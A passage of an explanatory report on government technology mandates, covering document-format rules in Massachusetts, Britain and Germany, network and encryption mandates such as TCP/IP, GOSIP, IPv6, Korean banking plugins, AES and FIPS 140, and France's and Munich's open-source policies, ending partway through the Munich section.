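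### Blind workers and their screen readers

Of the 46 opposing comments, seven came from public officials and six were copies of one form letter. The great majority of the rest came from blind people or representatives of disability organisations. Many blind office workers rely on a *screen reader*, software that speaks the text and menus on the screen. Screen readers have to get this information from the program in use, and their makers had spent years adapting them to Microsoft Office. The ODF format could store a letter well, but the programs built around it did not work properly with screen readers. If an agency met the rule by replacing Microsoft Office, its blind employees might no longer be able to do their jobs.

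The state added language on disabled users only at the last minute. *Disabled People Challenge Mass. OpenDocument Policy*, in InformationWeek, reported that the state's chief information officer, Peter Quinn, apologised at a public hearing for failing to consult disabled people's representatives but still defended the policy. InformationWeek judged the hearing a win for Microsoft. The problem was real, though the objection also suited the company. In August 2007 the trade group's president, Jonathan Zuck, could still say that, according to the state's own technical manual, no office program with built-in ODF support was accessible to people who used assistive devices.

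One way round the problem was to keep Microsoft Office and add software that translated its files into ODF. *Mass. Embraces MS' Open XML Document Format* (Galli, 2007) reported that most agencies used Office 2003 and that the state planned to rely on these translators. Disabled staff could then keep their familiar tools, but the state would also keep the supplier it wanted to depend on less. The Pentagon had made a similar mistake with Ada when it required people to use the language before adequate products existed.

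### Two resignations and a reversal

Quinn announced in December 2005 that he would resign. Channel Insider's *Massachusetts CIO Resigns Over OpenDocument* (2005) reported that he blamed the controversy and personal attacks. A Boston Globe article had raised questions about his travel to conferences, and an internal review had cleared him.

His successor, Louis Gutierrez, held the post until October 2006. eWeek's *Massachusetts CIO Change Worries ODF Supporters* (2006) quotes his resignation letter, in which he wrote that he was "presiding over the dismantling of an IT investment program". The legislature had ended its session without passing the bond that would have paid for the state's technology projects. Gutierrez's complaint was about money for technology in general, but ODF supporters saw his departure as a blow, and agencies could hardly convert to a new format without a budget.

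In July 2007 the acting chief information officer, Bethann Pepoli, published a draft that added OOXML to the list of approved formats. About 460 people and organisations commented, mostly on that change. Galli (2007), in *Mass. Gives Open XML the Official Green Light*, reported that the state approved both formats on August 1. Pepoli and Henry Dormitzer, a senior finance official, argued that the benefits of moving to any open format built on XML, the text-based markup shown above, outweighed concerns about either format. They left those concerns to the standards bodies.

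Updegrove, whom Galli quotes, accepted that OOXML now arguably met the test the state had used in 2005. He also said Microsoft had put "unrelenting pressure" on the state's technology division. He noted that about 30 products or organisations had adopted ODF, while Microsoft Office was the only implementation of OOXML. Agencies that already used Office needed little more than an add-on or an upgrade to comply with the revised rule.

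The broader policy continued after the dispute over formats. MassIT's *Enterprise Open Standards Policy* (2014) still required agencies to follow the open standards in the state's technical manual and to write the requirement into their tenders, but the policy itself named no format for office documents.

### An open specification from the same supplier

Route Fifty's *Massachusetts approves Open XML* links the state's 2005 policy to Microsoft's effort to standardize OOXML. The state accepted only formats with international standing, and ODF was the only office format that qualified. By late December 2005, about three months after the policy became final, Microsoft had submitted OOXML to Ecma International, an industry standards body. Ecma approved the format in 2006, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved it in 2008, after a first vote failed.

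The Massachusetts rule probably hastened Microsoft's decision to submit its formats to a standards body. The state bought too little software to threaten the company by itself, but other governments could have copied the policy. Legislators in five American states had proposed similar laws by 2007, though none passed. Microsoft might have submitted its formats later even without the rule, because a committee of European officials had already recommended in 2004 that it consider doing so.

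Whether this counts as success depends on which of the state's aims one considers. Kriss wanted future archivists to be able to read public records, and a published specification serves that purpose well even if Microsoft disappears. The OOXML specification helps competitors less. It runs to thousands of pages, partly because Microsoft had to reproduce the behaviour of its older programs, and a small company would find it hard to implement in full. Still, competitors no longer have to guess how the format works, and every serious office suite can now open .docx files.

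Massachusetts largely failed to reduce its dependence on one supplier. Most state workers kept using Microsoft Office, and once the state accepted OOXML, the rule gave agencies no reason to look elsewhere. Microsoft made a further concession in 2009 by adding ODF support to Office, which it had firmly refused to do in 2005. Agencies could then produce ODF files without a separate translator, but they could also comply with an ODF rule without considering another supplier.

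By 2007 the Massachusetts rule had become close to a functional requirement, since any supplier could qualify by publishing its format and having a standards body approve it. Zuck praised the state for moving beyond strict technology mandates. A rule of this kind gives the dominant supplier a reason to open its format, as Microsoft did, but it does not give customers a reason to switch suppliers.

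### Britain makes the choice Massachusetts abandoned

In July 2014 the British government told departments to publish documents meant only for reading as web pages or as PDF/A, a version of PDF designed for archiving. For documents that people edit or work on together, the Cabinet Office chose ODF and declined Microsoft's request to accept OOXML as well. Ministers had presented the plan partly as a way to save money, saying that the public sector had spent about £200 million on Microsoft Office since 2010.

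Britain had two advantages over Massachusetts. Its rule separated finished documents from working ones, so staff could publish most reports without using ODF. It also came five years after Microsoft added ODF to Office, which let a blind official keep using Word with her screen reader and save the file in the required format.

For the same reason, a department could comply without becoming any less dependent on Microsoft, by setting Word to save in ODF and renewing its contract. Judging the policy's effect would require knowing how many of the editable files that departments published were in ODF before and after 2014, and what departments spent on licences. The decision itself shows only that a national government could insist on a single format against the dominant supplier's wishes.

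### Germany's 2027 deadline

Germany has moved in stages towards using the OpenDocument Format (ODF) nationwide. Its federal and state governments coordinate their technology through the IT Planning Council (IT-Planungsrat). IT-Planungsrat (2025) records a unanimous vote on a proposal from Schleswig-Holstein, a state that has been replacing Microsoft Office with LibreOffice in its own administration. Interoperable Europe's *German public administration sets 2027 target for nationwide ODF standardisation* (2026), published on a European Commission website, traces the policy to a meeting of digital ministers five months earlier.

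| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Digital ministers ask the council to promote an open exchange format, such as ODF, by 2027, so far as existing systems allow |
| March 2025 | The council backs ODF as the standard for exchanging documents by 2027 and gives a standards board the job of carrying this out |
| November 2025 | The council decides that state administrations will gradually support ODF from January 1, 2027, with an evaluation in 2028 |
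| March 2026 | The council lists ODF among the standards for the Deutschland-Stack, a planned technology platform for all levels of government |

The council softened its wording between March and November 2025. In March it wanted ODF to *become the standard* for exchanging documents. In November it decided only that state administrations would gradually *support* it. An agency supports a format if its programs can open and save the files, and Microsoft Office has been able to do that with ODF since 2009. Read literally, the November decision would let a state keep its current software and habits.

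The council adopted a firmer rule for another standard at the same November meeting. According to IT-Planungsrat (2026), it made the XBildung data standard binding for digital school and university certificates from the start of 2029, with a two-year transition beginning in 2027. The ODF decision contains no such obligation and no deadline for completing the transition.

The standards board met eight days after the November decision on ODF. Its minutes (Benner, 2026, *9. Sitzung des Föderalen IT-Standardisierungsboards*) list the decision among several that affect the board but record no discussion of how to carry it out. Members asked for an overview of all the tasks delegated to them, and the federal digital ministry was hiring consultants to examine the board's role. A single meeting so soon after the decision proves little, but it suggests that the council gave the job to a body that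 was unsure of its own responsibilities.

The Deutschland-Stack may turn out to matter more. Vitako (2026), the association of municipal IT providers, gives 2028 as the target for building it. heise online's *Deutschland-Stack* says that the list of standards is binding and that federal, state and local governments are to use the platform's solutions when they build new systems or develop existing ones. In a statement published by FOSS Force (2026), the Document Foundation said the framework allows only two document formats, ODF and PDF/UA (an accessible form of PDF), and welcomed the choice.

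The list itself is less sweeping. IT-Planungsrat's *Deutschland-Stack* (2026) names ODF and PDF/UA alongside general data formats such as XML and CSV. Its omission of OOXML is meaningful, but it neither forbids other formats nor sets a deadline for documents. An agency building a new permit system would have good reason to make it produce ODF, but one that keeps its old Word templates would face no obvious pressure to replace them.

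The federal digital ministry also had no automated way to check compliance with the framework's wider goals, such as independence from suppliers and ease of switching. One of its officials explained that these criteria for judging technologies in the Stack were still only guidance (Föderales IT-Standardisierungsboard, *Unterlagen zur 12. Sitzung*, 2026).

Germany considered accessibility earlier in the process than Massachusetts did. PDF/UA exists to make documents usable with screen readers, and heise online connects its selection with recent German accessibility law. The ministry's criteria also count accessibility among the legal requirements that a technology should support. However, the standards board's own scheme for judging general-purpose standards, adopted in 2025, has twelve headings, and none of them is accessibility. Massachusetts officials discovered that a format can meet every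 formal test of openness and still be unusable for some employees because of the programs that implement it.

The Deutschland-Stack list also covers artificial intelligence. It names protocols that let AI agents connect to tools and to one another, but leaves formats for selecting and exchanging language models to be decided later, so for now German officials have clearer guidance on keeping documents portable than on switching between models.

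### The default setting

Microsoft's format remains strong even in new European office software. The German company Nextcloud recently released a desktop version of Euro-Office, an open-source suite that its backers promote as a way for Europe to control its own technology. When Vignoli (2026, *Euro-Office and the default format*) tested it on November 29, 2026, the start screen offered new documents in Microsoft's formats but not in ODF. Users could choose ODF when they saved a file, but neither they nor their administrators could make it the default.

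Vignoli admits that the choice makes commercial sense, because people receive .docx files every day and will not adopt a program that handles them badly. But he objects that most users never change a default, so public bodies that install the software to gain independence will keep producing files in Microsoft's format. He calls the result "Microsoft sovereignty on your own server". His organisation promotes a rival suite. Nextcloud also offers another office package that focuses on ODF, so customers who care about the format have an alternative.

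Euro-Office can also be seen as a late benefit of the pressure on Microsoft to publish its specification. An agency can now stop using Microsoft's programs and keep the files its staff and the public expect, which would have been much harder in 2005. But Microsoft still controls the format in practice because most people use its programs, and rivals have to match what it does. If a German state installed Euro-Office in January 2027, it would have left Microsoft Office and would satisfy the council's request to support ODF, but its staff would still create every new letter as a .docx file.

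## What happened when governments required network protocols and encryption methods?

Office workers can convert a file from one format to another and put up with a few misplaced tables. But computers that follow different *network protocols*, the sets of rules for exchanging data, cannot communicate unless another machine translates between them. Likewise, a recipient can unscramble an encrypted message only with software that supports the sender's method. The six rules below had very different results, even though this need for compatibility should make a strong case for moving everyone at once.

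| Rule | Dates | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers on the US military's research network must use TCP/IP | Cut-off on January 1, 1983 | TCP/IP replaced the old protocol | Working software, a year of overlap and a real shutdown |
| US agencies must buy OSI network products (GOSIP) | 1990 to 1995 | Agencies left much of the equipment unused | The market had adopted TCP/IP |
| US agencies must move to IPv6 | Targets since 2005, the latest for September 2025 | No agency had announced success by October 2025 | The old protocol still works, and delay carries no penalty |
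| Korean banks must use a national cipher, certificates and security programs | Late 1990s to 2015 | Customers depended on one browser | Browsers did not support the required technology |
| US agencies must use the Advanced Encryption Standard | Since 2001 | The cipher spread worldwide | An open contest, and a design anyone could adopt |
| US agencies must use validated encryption products (FIPS 140) | Since the 1990s | Suppliers comply but wait a long time | Too few reviewers for the number of products |

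### The cut-off of 1983

ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began building a computer network called the ARPANET in 1969. Its computers, known as *hosts*, communicated through the Network Control Program (NCP), which was inadequate for the radio and satellite networks ARPA was also developing. In 1973 researchers started work on protocols that could connect networks of any kind, which became TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries small packets of data from one network to the next, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes sure they arrive complete and in the right order.

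*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) gave each organisation on the network a little over a year to switch from NCP to TCP/IP. Organisations had to start work by January 1982 and finish before January 1, 1983, when NCP would go out of service. New hosts could use only TCP/IP. Several hosts were already running the new protocols when Postel published the plan. The plan also covered remote login, file transfer and email, the three services people used the network for.

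During the changeover some hosts would use only NCP and others only TCP/IP. ARPA therefore designated a few machines as relays that used both. Postel estimated their load by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, because each such pair would need a relay to communicate. If the network's 200 or so hosts had split evenly, the result would have been:

100 × 100 = 10,000

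But he expected most existing hosts to run both protocols for a while, and those hosts needed no relay. For September 1982 he forecast 100 hosts with both protocols, 85 with only NCP and 45 with only TCP/IP:

85 × 45 = 3,825

This was the highest load in his forecast, which he called speculative. He expected the load to fall to zero by the end of the year as the last NCP-only hosts converted.

In December 1981, the trade paper Computerworld warned that ARPANET's switch from NCP to TCP/IP would cause massive disruption to a network that people now needed for their work, according to the French network engineer Bortzmeyer. He adds that the deadline, January 1, 1983, was more the day support for NCP ended than the day everybody switched. TCP/IP replaced NCP entirely and still carries the internet's traffic.

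The order succeeded partly because the network was small and its users were technically skilled. ARPA also controlled the network and could shut off the old protocol. Software for the new protocol existed before the deadline, which was not true of good Ada compilers. Without the order, most host operators would have had little reason to change, since NCP still connected them to everyone they knew.

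### GOSIP and the products left in their wrapping

While TCP/IP was spreading, the International Organization for Standardization was developing a rival family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to let computers from any manufacturer work together. Many governments expected OSI to prevail. In September 1986, the US National Bureau of Standards brought together 19 government organisations to agree on a common way of buying OSI products, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The bureau, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, wrote the result into a rule for federal agencies, a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) called the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP).

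The technical report *GOSIP Overview* gives February 15, 1989 as the date of adoption and August 15, 1990 as the start of enforcement. The rule was binding for new network products and services and for major upgrades. It was meant partly to give agencies more suppliers to choose from, and NIST also wanted it to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products.

The US government was now requiring agencies to buy OSI products, although its military had adopted the rival TCP/IP protocols years earlier. TCP/IP had working products and a growing number of users, and it came with widely used versions of the Unix operating system. An agency that switched to OSI could have communicated with fewer people.

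GOSIP also applied only to what agencies bought, so an agency could comply by ordering OSI software and then run TCP/IP, as many apparently did. Tech Monitor reported that, according to observers, most of the OSI technology agencies bought under the rule was still in its wrapping. This is trade-press hearsay, not a count, but nobody seems to have expected much resistance to repeal.

In early 1994 a federal panel on internetworking concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, and advised agencies to choose protocols on technical and market grounds. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement to specify GOSIP. Agencies could still buy OSI products, but they could now also choose other "open, voluntary standards", including those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains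 TCP/IP. The revised rule, which was closer to a functional requirement, kept the aims of more suppliers and lower costs but dropped the aim of stimulating OSI products.

GOSIP was enforced for less than five years. It probably did limited lasting damage, because agencies could ignore the products they had bought. But they still paid for them, and no source gives the total cost.

### Twenty years of IPv6 targets

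The ARPANET adopted the version of IP now called IPv4, which gives each device a 32-bit address. That allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for today's internet. IPv6, developed in 1998, uses 128-bit addresses, which provide a practically unlimited supply. A device that uses only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6, so most organisations run both (*dual-stack*).

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets technology policy for US agencies, has ordered them to move to IPv6 three times. In 2005 it told agencies to make their core networks ready for IPv6 by 2008. In 2010 it required IPv6 on public websites and similar services by the end of fiscal 2012, and on internal networks by the end of fiscal 2014. Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012) reported that on the last day of fiscal 2012, 16% of the 1,494 government domains NIST checked had enabled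 IPv6, 37% were working on it and 47% had made no progress.

OMB's third order, in November 2020, was much more demanding. Agencies now had to run equipment in *IPv6-only* environments, which meant removing IPv4 as well as adding IPv6. A presentation by DeMar (2021) lists the targets as follows:

| End of fiscal year | Minimum share of network equipment that is IPv6-only |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% |
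| 2024 | 50% |
| 2025 (September 30, 2025) | 80% |

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) missed the first target. *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspector general, found that the agency had missed most of the preparatory steps too. OMB had wanted every agency to test one IPv6-only system by the end of fiscal 2021. The IRS could find no record of a test and ran one only after the auditors asked for it in November 2023. It had not published its IPv6 policy because staff thought the requirement applied to departments, not to bureaus within them. It had also listed the wrong number of devices for conversion and let three of the five waivers the auditors checked lapse without the required annual renewal.

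The IRS had instead set a goal of making 85% of its equipment dual-stack by December 2023. That was sensible for an agency that every taxpayer must be able to reach, but dual-stack was the goal of the older orders, not the new one. FedScoop reported that the agency also resisted the auditors' recommendation to reach 50% by the end of fiscal 2024.

The government does not appear to have published an overall figure for the 80% target. The best available assessment comes from a former technology co-chair of the Federal IPv6 Task Force, who has an interest in the policy because he helped shape it. In HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, he noted that no agency had publicly announced reaching 80% by October 2025, and took this as a strong sign that most had fallen well short. His inference is reasonable because agencies usually publicise their successes, but it does not establish whether a typical agency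 reached 10% or 60%.

Public websites offer a partial check on progress. IPinfo's *The State of IPv6 Across US Government* found IPv6 on 27.1% of the .gov domains it classed as federal or other, and on only seven of 160 military domains. These figures count any site reachable over IPv6, including dual-stack ones, so they measure something easier than the 80% target. They also leave out internal equipment, which makes up most of a large network. IPinfo found that the contractor Cloudflare served about 71% of the IPv6-capable .gov sites at all levels of government. Cloudflare turns IPv6 on by default, so much of the progress probably came from that setting and not from agencies' decisions.

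The former co-chair gives six reasons for the delay: old systems, tight budgets, too few trained staff, uneven support from suppliers, caution and a lack of enforcement. Enforcement seems the most important, judging by a comparison of the IPv6 orders with the ARPANET's. ARPA could switch off NCP, but OMB cannot switch off IPv4, which much of the public still uses, and it attached no serious penalty to missing a deadline. A dual-stack agency already has everything it needs to communicate, so removing IPv4 brings it costs now and modest benefits later. Removal would leave staff with less to maintain and to defend against attackers, and TIGTA warned that the complexity of running two protocols causes errors. But an agency that has delayed for years has seen little go visibly wrong.

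### How Korea's security rules tied customers to one browser

South Korea's rules on online banking bound private banks as well as public bodies. They are the clearest case of security regulation that entrenched an insecure system. No single rule ordered Koreans to use Microsoft's browser. The dependence grew over about a decade, as follows:

1. In the 1990s the US government restricted the encryption in browsers sold abroad to 40-bit keys, and later to 56-bit keys. A key is a secret number, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities that an attacker must try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker with good computers to try them all.
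2. In 1998 a Korean government agency developed SEED, a cipher with 128-bit keys, and the government required its use in the public and financial sectors.
3. No standard browser supported SEED, so banks had to give customers an extra program, called a *plugin*, to do the encryption.
4. A 1999 law gave digital signatures made with state-approved certificates the same force as handwritten ones. From 2002 the certificates were compulsory for online banking and much online shopping. A customer's certificate and secret key usually sat in files on the customer's computer, which ordinary web pages cannot read, so the plugin needed access to them.
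5. Internet Explorer was the dominant browser, and Microsoft's *ActiveX* technology let a web page run a program with access to files and devices. Banks and security companies built their plugins with ActiveX, which worked only in Internet Explorer.
6. Anyone who wanted to bank online then needed Internet Explorer on Windows. According to NDTV's *How South Korea became slave to Microsoft Internet Explorer*, web developers began to design all kinds of sites for that browser, not just banks and shops.
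7. In 2005 a thief recorded a customer's keystrokes, obtained the certificate password and took money from the account. Regulators responded in 2006 by requiring firewalls, software against keystroke recording and similar programs. Security companies built those with ActiveX too.

The United States eventually lifted its export limits, which removed the original reason for SEED. Korea still kept adding its own layers on top of browsers' standard encryption (Palant, 2023, *South Korea's online security dead end*). By then, letting banks use an ordinary cipher would not have been enough, because the certificate rule also depended on a program that could read the customer's files.

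Customers had few ways to object. Kim Ki-chang, a law professor at Korea University, spent six years challenging the system in court, but the Supreme Court ended his case (Kim (2009), *Court Defends Microsoft Browser Monoculture*, Korea Times). In June 2010 the same newspaper reported that the government was admitting the framework had been a mistake (Kim (2010), *Non-MS tools to be used for e-banking*). By then over 90% of Korean browsing used Internet Explorer, and customers could not bank on their new smartphones.

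### Did the Korean programs make banking safer?

The weak points lay outside SEED itself. In *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011) listed more security features at Korean banks than at two British banks and one American bank, but judged that these features offered at best a modest improvement because an attacker could go around them. A digital signature, for example, is only as safe as the secret key that produces it. In a government survey of 849 users, only 1.8% kept their key on a dedicated security device such as a smart card. The rest kept it in a password-protected file, and about 63% of users had a password that was the same as, or similar to, one they used elsewhere. Two hackers recorded victims' passwords, obtained their keys and stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts.

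The banks' firewall ran only during a banking session, so malicious software could wait until the customer logged off to send out stolen data. Korean users also missed improvements in rival browsers, such as Chrome's practice of running each tab separately to contain an attack. Every bank asked customers to approve software from a web page, which probably taught them to accept similar requests from criminals. Kim and colleagues cite a security firm's estimate that Korea accounted for 31.1% of the world's malware. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of the banking rules, because Korea also had unusually fast and widespread internet access.

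Kim and colleagues also surveyed users. Of 80 people who had tried both Korean and foreign online banking, 56 preferred the foreign service, mostly because it was simpler or followed web standards. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean service, 14 said it felt safer. The respondents were volunteers, and a follow-up survey suggested that people with experience of both were younger and better educated than average.

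Kim and colleagues recommended that bank regulators specify the outcome and leave the method to the banks. If a bank has to reimburse defrauded customers, it has a reason to find protection that works and to replace it when criminals adapt. A regulator using this approach would need reliable fraud figures to tell whether it was working, and Korea did not publish them.

The Korean government ended the legal requirement to use certificates and security programs in 2015. Foreigners had been unable to shop on Korean sites, and Microsoft was abandoning ActiveX. But most banks kept requiring the software as company policy. Developers replaced the ActiveX plugins with ordinary programs that run whenever the computer is on and wait for instructions from web pages.

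Yun, Jeong and colleagues, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, examined these newer programs a decade after the repeal. Eleven of Korea's 17 leading banks still required them for login. In a survey of 400 people, matched to Korean internet users by age and sex, 97% of online banking customers had installed the software, and 59% of all respondents did not understand what it did. The researchers found 19 vulnerabilities, which suppliers have since patched. One let an attacker record keystrokes through a program meant to prevent this.

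The researchers also inspected the computers of 48 volunteers, most of them in their twenties, and found an average of nine such programs on each. More than half of the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier, partly because each bank distributes its own copy. One insurer was still offering a 2019 version of a program, while a public service offered one from August 2023.

According to reports that Yun and colleagues cite, North Korean hackers exploited flaws in this software in 2023, in attacks that affected 61 institutions and more than ten million computers. A mandate had put the same few programs on nearly every computer in the country, so a flaw in any one of them exposed a very large number of people. The old cipher rule has also been slow to disappear. According to a 2024 headline in the Korean trade publication Boan News, the country would allow AES, the international encryption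 standard, from 2026.

### AES, a contest before a rule

Like Korea, the United States needed a new cipher in the late 1990s. Its Data Encryption Standard (DES) dated from the 1970s, and computers could by then try every possible 56-bit key. In September 1997 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit a replacement. It received 15 acceptable designs, published them and asked for comments in two rounds. Rival teams had an incentive to look for weaknesses in one another's designs. The National Security Agency gave NIST simulations of how the five finalists would perform in hardware. NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in December 2001 announced it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

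AES was compulsory for US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information and voluntary for everyone else. Companies could implement it without paying for a licence, and makers of browsers, phones and processors built it in. American officials could use their bank's website without a plugin because their browsers already supported the cipher the government required. SEED and AES both came from government programmes, and both use 128-bit blocks and strong keys. Their outcomes differed mainly because AES was more widely adopted.

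Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, put the benefit at $250 billion over about twenty years. NIST commissioned the study. The researchers surveyed organisations that use encryption and companies that make encryption hardware and software, asked about costs and benefits, and then extrapolated from the answers. MeriTalk and Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, report the results for three groups:

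| Who receives the benefit | Benefit for each dollar NIST spent |
|---|---|
| The most conservative estimate | $29 |
| The 169 survey respondents | $70 |
| The whole economy | $1,976 |

NIST's costs were $127 million in present value and the respondents' benefits were about $8.9 billion, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 70 to 1. More than 95% of the $250 billion estimate comes from assuming that the rest of the economy gained in the same way as the organisations that responded. That assumption may be generous, because organisations that care about encryption were probably more likely to respond.

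The estimate also depends on what would have happened without NIST's programme. Banks and software companies had strong reasons to replace DES, and they might have agreed on another cipher, perhaps later and with more confusion. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who helped design one of the losing finalists, wrote when the study came out that he had "no idea" how to begin assessing its quality (Schneier (2018), in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit*). At the conservative ratio of 29 to 1, the benefits would still be about $3.7 billion, so the programme was very probably worth its cost.

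None of these figures isolates the effect of the mandate on agencies. Federal demand gave suppliers a reason to support AES early, but most of its users have never been required to adopt it. The contest and the freely available design probably did more to spread AES than the order did, though the government held the contest because it needed to equip federal agencies.

### FIPS 140 and the problem of approved versions

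A good cipher can still fail if a programmer implements it badly, for instance by generating predictable keys. An official buying a product cannot see such a mistake, so NIST's FIPS 140 standard requires agencies to protect sensitive information with *validated cryptographic modules*. A module is the part of a product that does the encryption, such as a software library in a web server or a chip in a storage device.

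The supplier pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module against the standard. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian government. After the laboratory pays a fee, the report waits for a government reviewer, who may send questions back. If the module passes, the programme issues a certificate, normally valid for five years.

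The certificate covers a particular version. Suppose an agency's web server uses the certified version 1 of an encryption library. Researchers discover that attackers can extract its keys, and a week later the supplier releases a fix as version 1.1. Only version 1 is on the approved list, so the agency must either break the rule to install the fix or keep using a library that attackers can exploit. NIST has shorter reviews for some small changes, but even those take time. An agency that had to certify AI models version by version would face this choice more often, since developers release new models every few months.

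The change from FIPS 140-2 to the stricter FIPS 140-3 created the same difficulty on a larger scale. The programme began accepting modules for review under the new standard in 2022. That June, NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog" and told agencies to keep using modules approved under the old standard until replacements became available. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec, reports that only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 by February 2024.

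NIST then issued interim certificates to modules that had been waiting since before 2024. The certificates lasted two years instead of five, and *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from the testing laboratory atsec, attributed their "reduced assurance" to a less rigorous review. NIST had shortened the queue partly by checking modules less thoroughly.

The relief did not last. In an October 2025 presentation, Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in the government's part of the process and another 243 still in laboratories. The programme had about 15 staff by his estimate and had issued seven certificates in August and September. At that pace, clearing the 236 would have taken more than five years, but he also reported plans to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026, partly by reviewing some simpler modules more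 narrowly. Laboratories could no longer submit updates to modules validated under the old standard, so a supplier that fixed a flaw in one of them would apparently have had to join the longer queue.

Estimates of the total wait vary. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, written before the old certificates expired, estimated that the wait for a review to begin was almost two years, that the whole process took 18 to 30 months, and that it could easily cost more than $200,000. That cost is a bigger burden for a new competitor than for a large technology company, so the rule probably favours established suppliers.

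The queue seems to have shortened since. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026), writing for a company that sells validated modules, reported significant progress on the backlog over the previous year. The company's new module, which adds encryption designed to resist quantum computers, had passed its laboratory tests and joined the government queue on May 19, 2026.

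On September 21, 2026, FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list. Agencies may keep using modules approved under that older, less strict standard in existing systems, but any new system they buy needs a module with a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

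## What happened where governments required or preferred open-source software?

France, the city of Munich and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein told their agencies to favour open-source software when buying, mostly to cut licence fees and depend less on Microsoft. The United States and Switzerland told theirs to publish the code they pay for. The purchasing rules are better documented, and an economist has tried to estimate what would have happened without one of them.

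### France's instruction of 2012

In September 2012 Jean-Marc Ayrault, the French prime minister, told ministries to consider open-source software whenever they bought new technology or made major changes to an existing application. In the instruction, Circulaire 5608, he listed lower costs, better security and more competition among suppliers as likely benefits. It was milder than a default mandate because a ministry could apparently comply by considering open source and then buying a commercial product.

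In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (2019), Nagle, then at Harvard Business School, looked for the instruction's effects outside government. He counted code changes on GitHub, the main website where open-source programmers store and share their work. His data covered 62 million changes made between January 2009 and September 2016 by people whose profiles placed them in one of 22 European countries. He compared the growth in code changes in France with the growth in 20 of the other countries, a method called *difference-in-differences*, and tested Italy separately. He adjusted for differences between countries such as population, income and internet access.

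Nagle's most cautious estimate was that the instruction led to about 49,700 extra changes a month in France, or nearly 600,000 a year. To put a price on them, he assumed that each change added one line of code and calculated what it would cost to hire programmers to write those lines:

215.1 months of work × $7,735 a month ≈ $1.66 million

That comes to about $20 million a year. He also estimated that the share of companies using open-source software rose by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points a year. By his estimate, France also gained 23 to 42 extra IT start-ups a year, a 9% to 18% increase.

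The figure for companies is indirect. When Nagle compared company use in France and elsewhere before and after the instruction, he found no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. He got the positive figure by multiplying the extra code changes by the relationship between code changes and company use across all the countries. A similar calculation for employment implies that each new French contributor on GitHub brought 48 to 102 new IT jobs. Nagle admits that this looks very high but argues that only a fraction of the people the instruction drew to open source appear on GitHub. It seems more likely that contributors and IT jobs were both growing for other reasons.

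### Would France have grown as fast anyway?

Difference-in-differences assumes that without the instruction, French code changes would have risen by the same number as the average elsewhere. That is doubtful, because GitHub was new and activity on it was multiplying everywhere. A country that started with more programmers would have added more changes even if its government had done nothing. Nagle's results before any adjustment imply these monthly averages:

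| | Before the instruction | After | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 20,500 | 164,700 | 144,200 | 8.0 times |
| Average of the 20 comparison countries | 6,000 | 52,900 | 46,900 | 8.9 times |
| Italy | 5,000 | 51,400 | 46,400 | 10.3 times |

France added about 97,000 more changes a month than the average country, and Nagle's method attributes that difference to the instruction. In percentage terms, though, France's number of changes grew slightly more slowly than the others'. His adjustments reduce the estimate to between 50,000 and 72,000, but none of them allows for a larger country gaining more from GitHub's growth.

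Nagle used Italy to try to rule out other explanations for the French result. In August 2012 Italy passed a law that was stricter on paper than the French instruction, since agencies could buy commercial software only if they showed that it would be cheaper. Italy's constitutional court had upheld a regional preference for open source two years earlier. But nobody enforced the law. Nine months after it passed, the group responsible for guidance on comparing costs had issued none, and in 2016 the agency that had pushed for the law was still ignoring it. Nagle found no effect on Italian code changes and concluded that enforcement made the difference in France. But Italy began at about the average level, so his method would have shown little extra growth there whatever the law did. Italian activity grew faster than French activity in proportion.

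Nagle's second comparison is more convincing. He built a "synthetic France" from other countries, weighted to match France almost exactly before the instruction, at about 20,660 changes a month each. Afterwards France was ahead in most months, and the gap widened. This method accounts for the difference in size, but he presents the gap only as a graph, so the $20 million figure still comes from the weaker method. France also launched a national programme for start-ups, La French Tech, in 2013, the year a large free programming school called 42 opened in Paris. Either could have produced some of the growth.

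The instruction may have encouraged French programmers to contribute more, but probably by less than the headline figure. Nagle did not measure what ministries bought, so the study cannot show whether they bought more open-source software or saved money, which were the instruction's main purposes.

### Munich's move to Linux and back

According to Interoperable Europe, Munich's city council decided on June 16, 2004 to move the city's office computers to open-source software, after commissioning a consultancy to compare the options. The city developed its own version of Linux, a free operating system, and called it LiMux. The city passed its target of 12,000 workstations by the end of 2012 and finished the rollout in 2013, nearly ten years after it began.

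Sources differ on how much of the city had moved to Linux. An encyclopedia article on WordDisk gives 12,600 of 15,500 desktops by 2012, or about 81%. Silicon UK gives 14,800 of 29,000 users, or about 51%. On either count, the city had to run Linux and Windows side by side.

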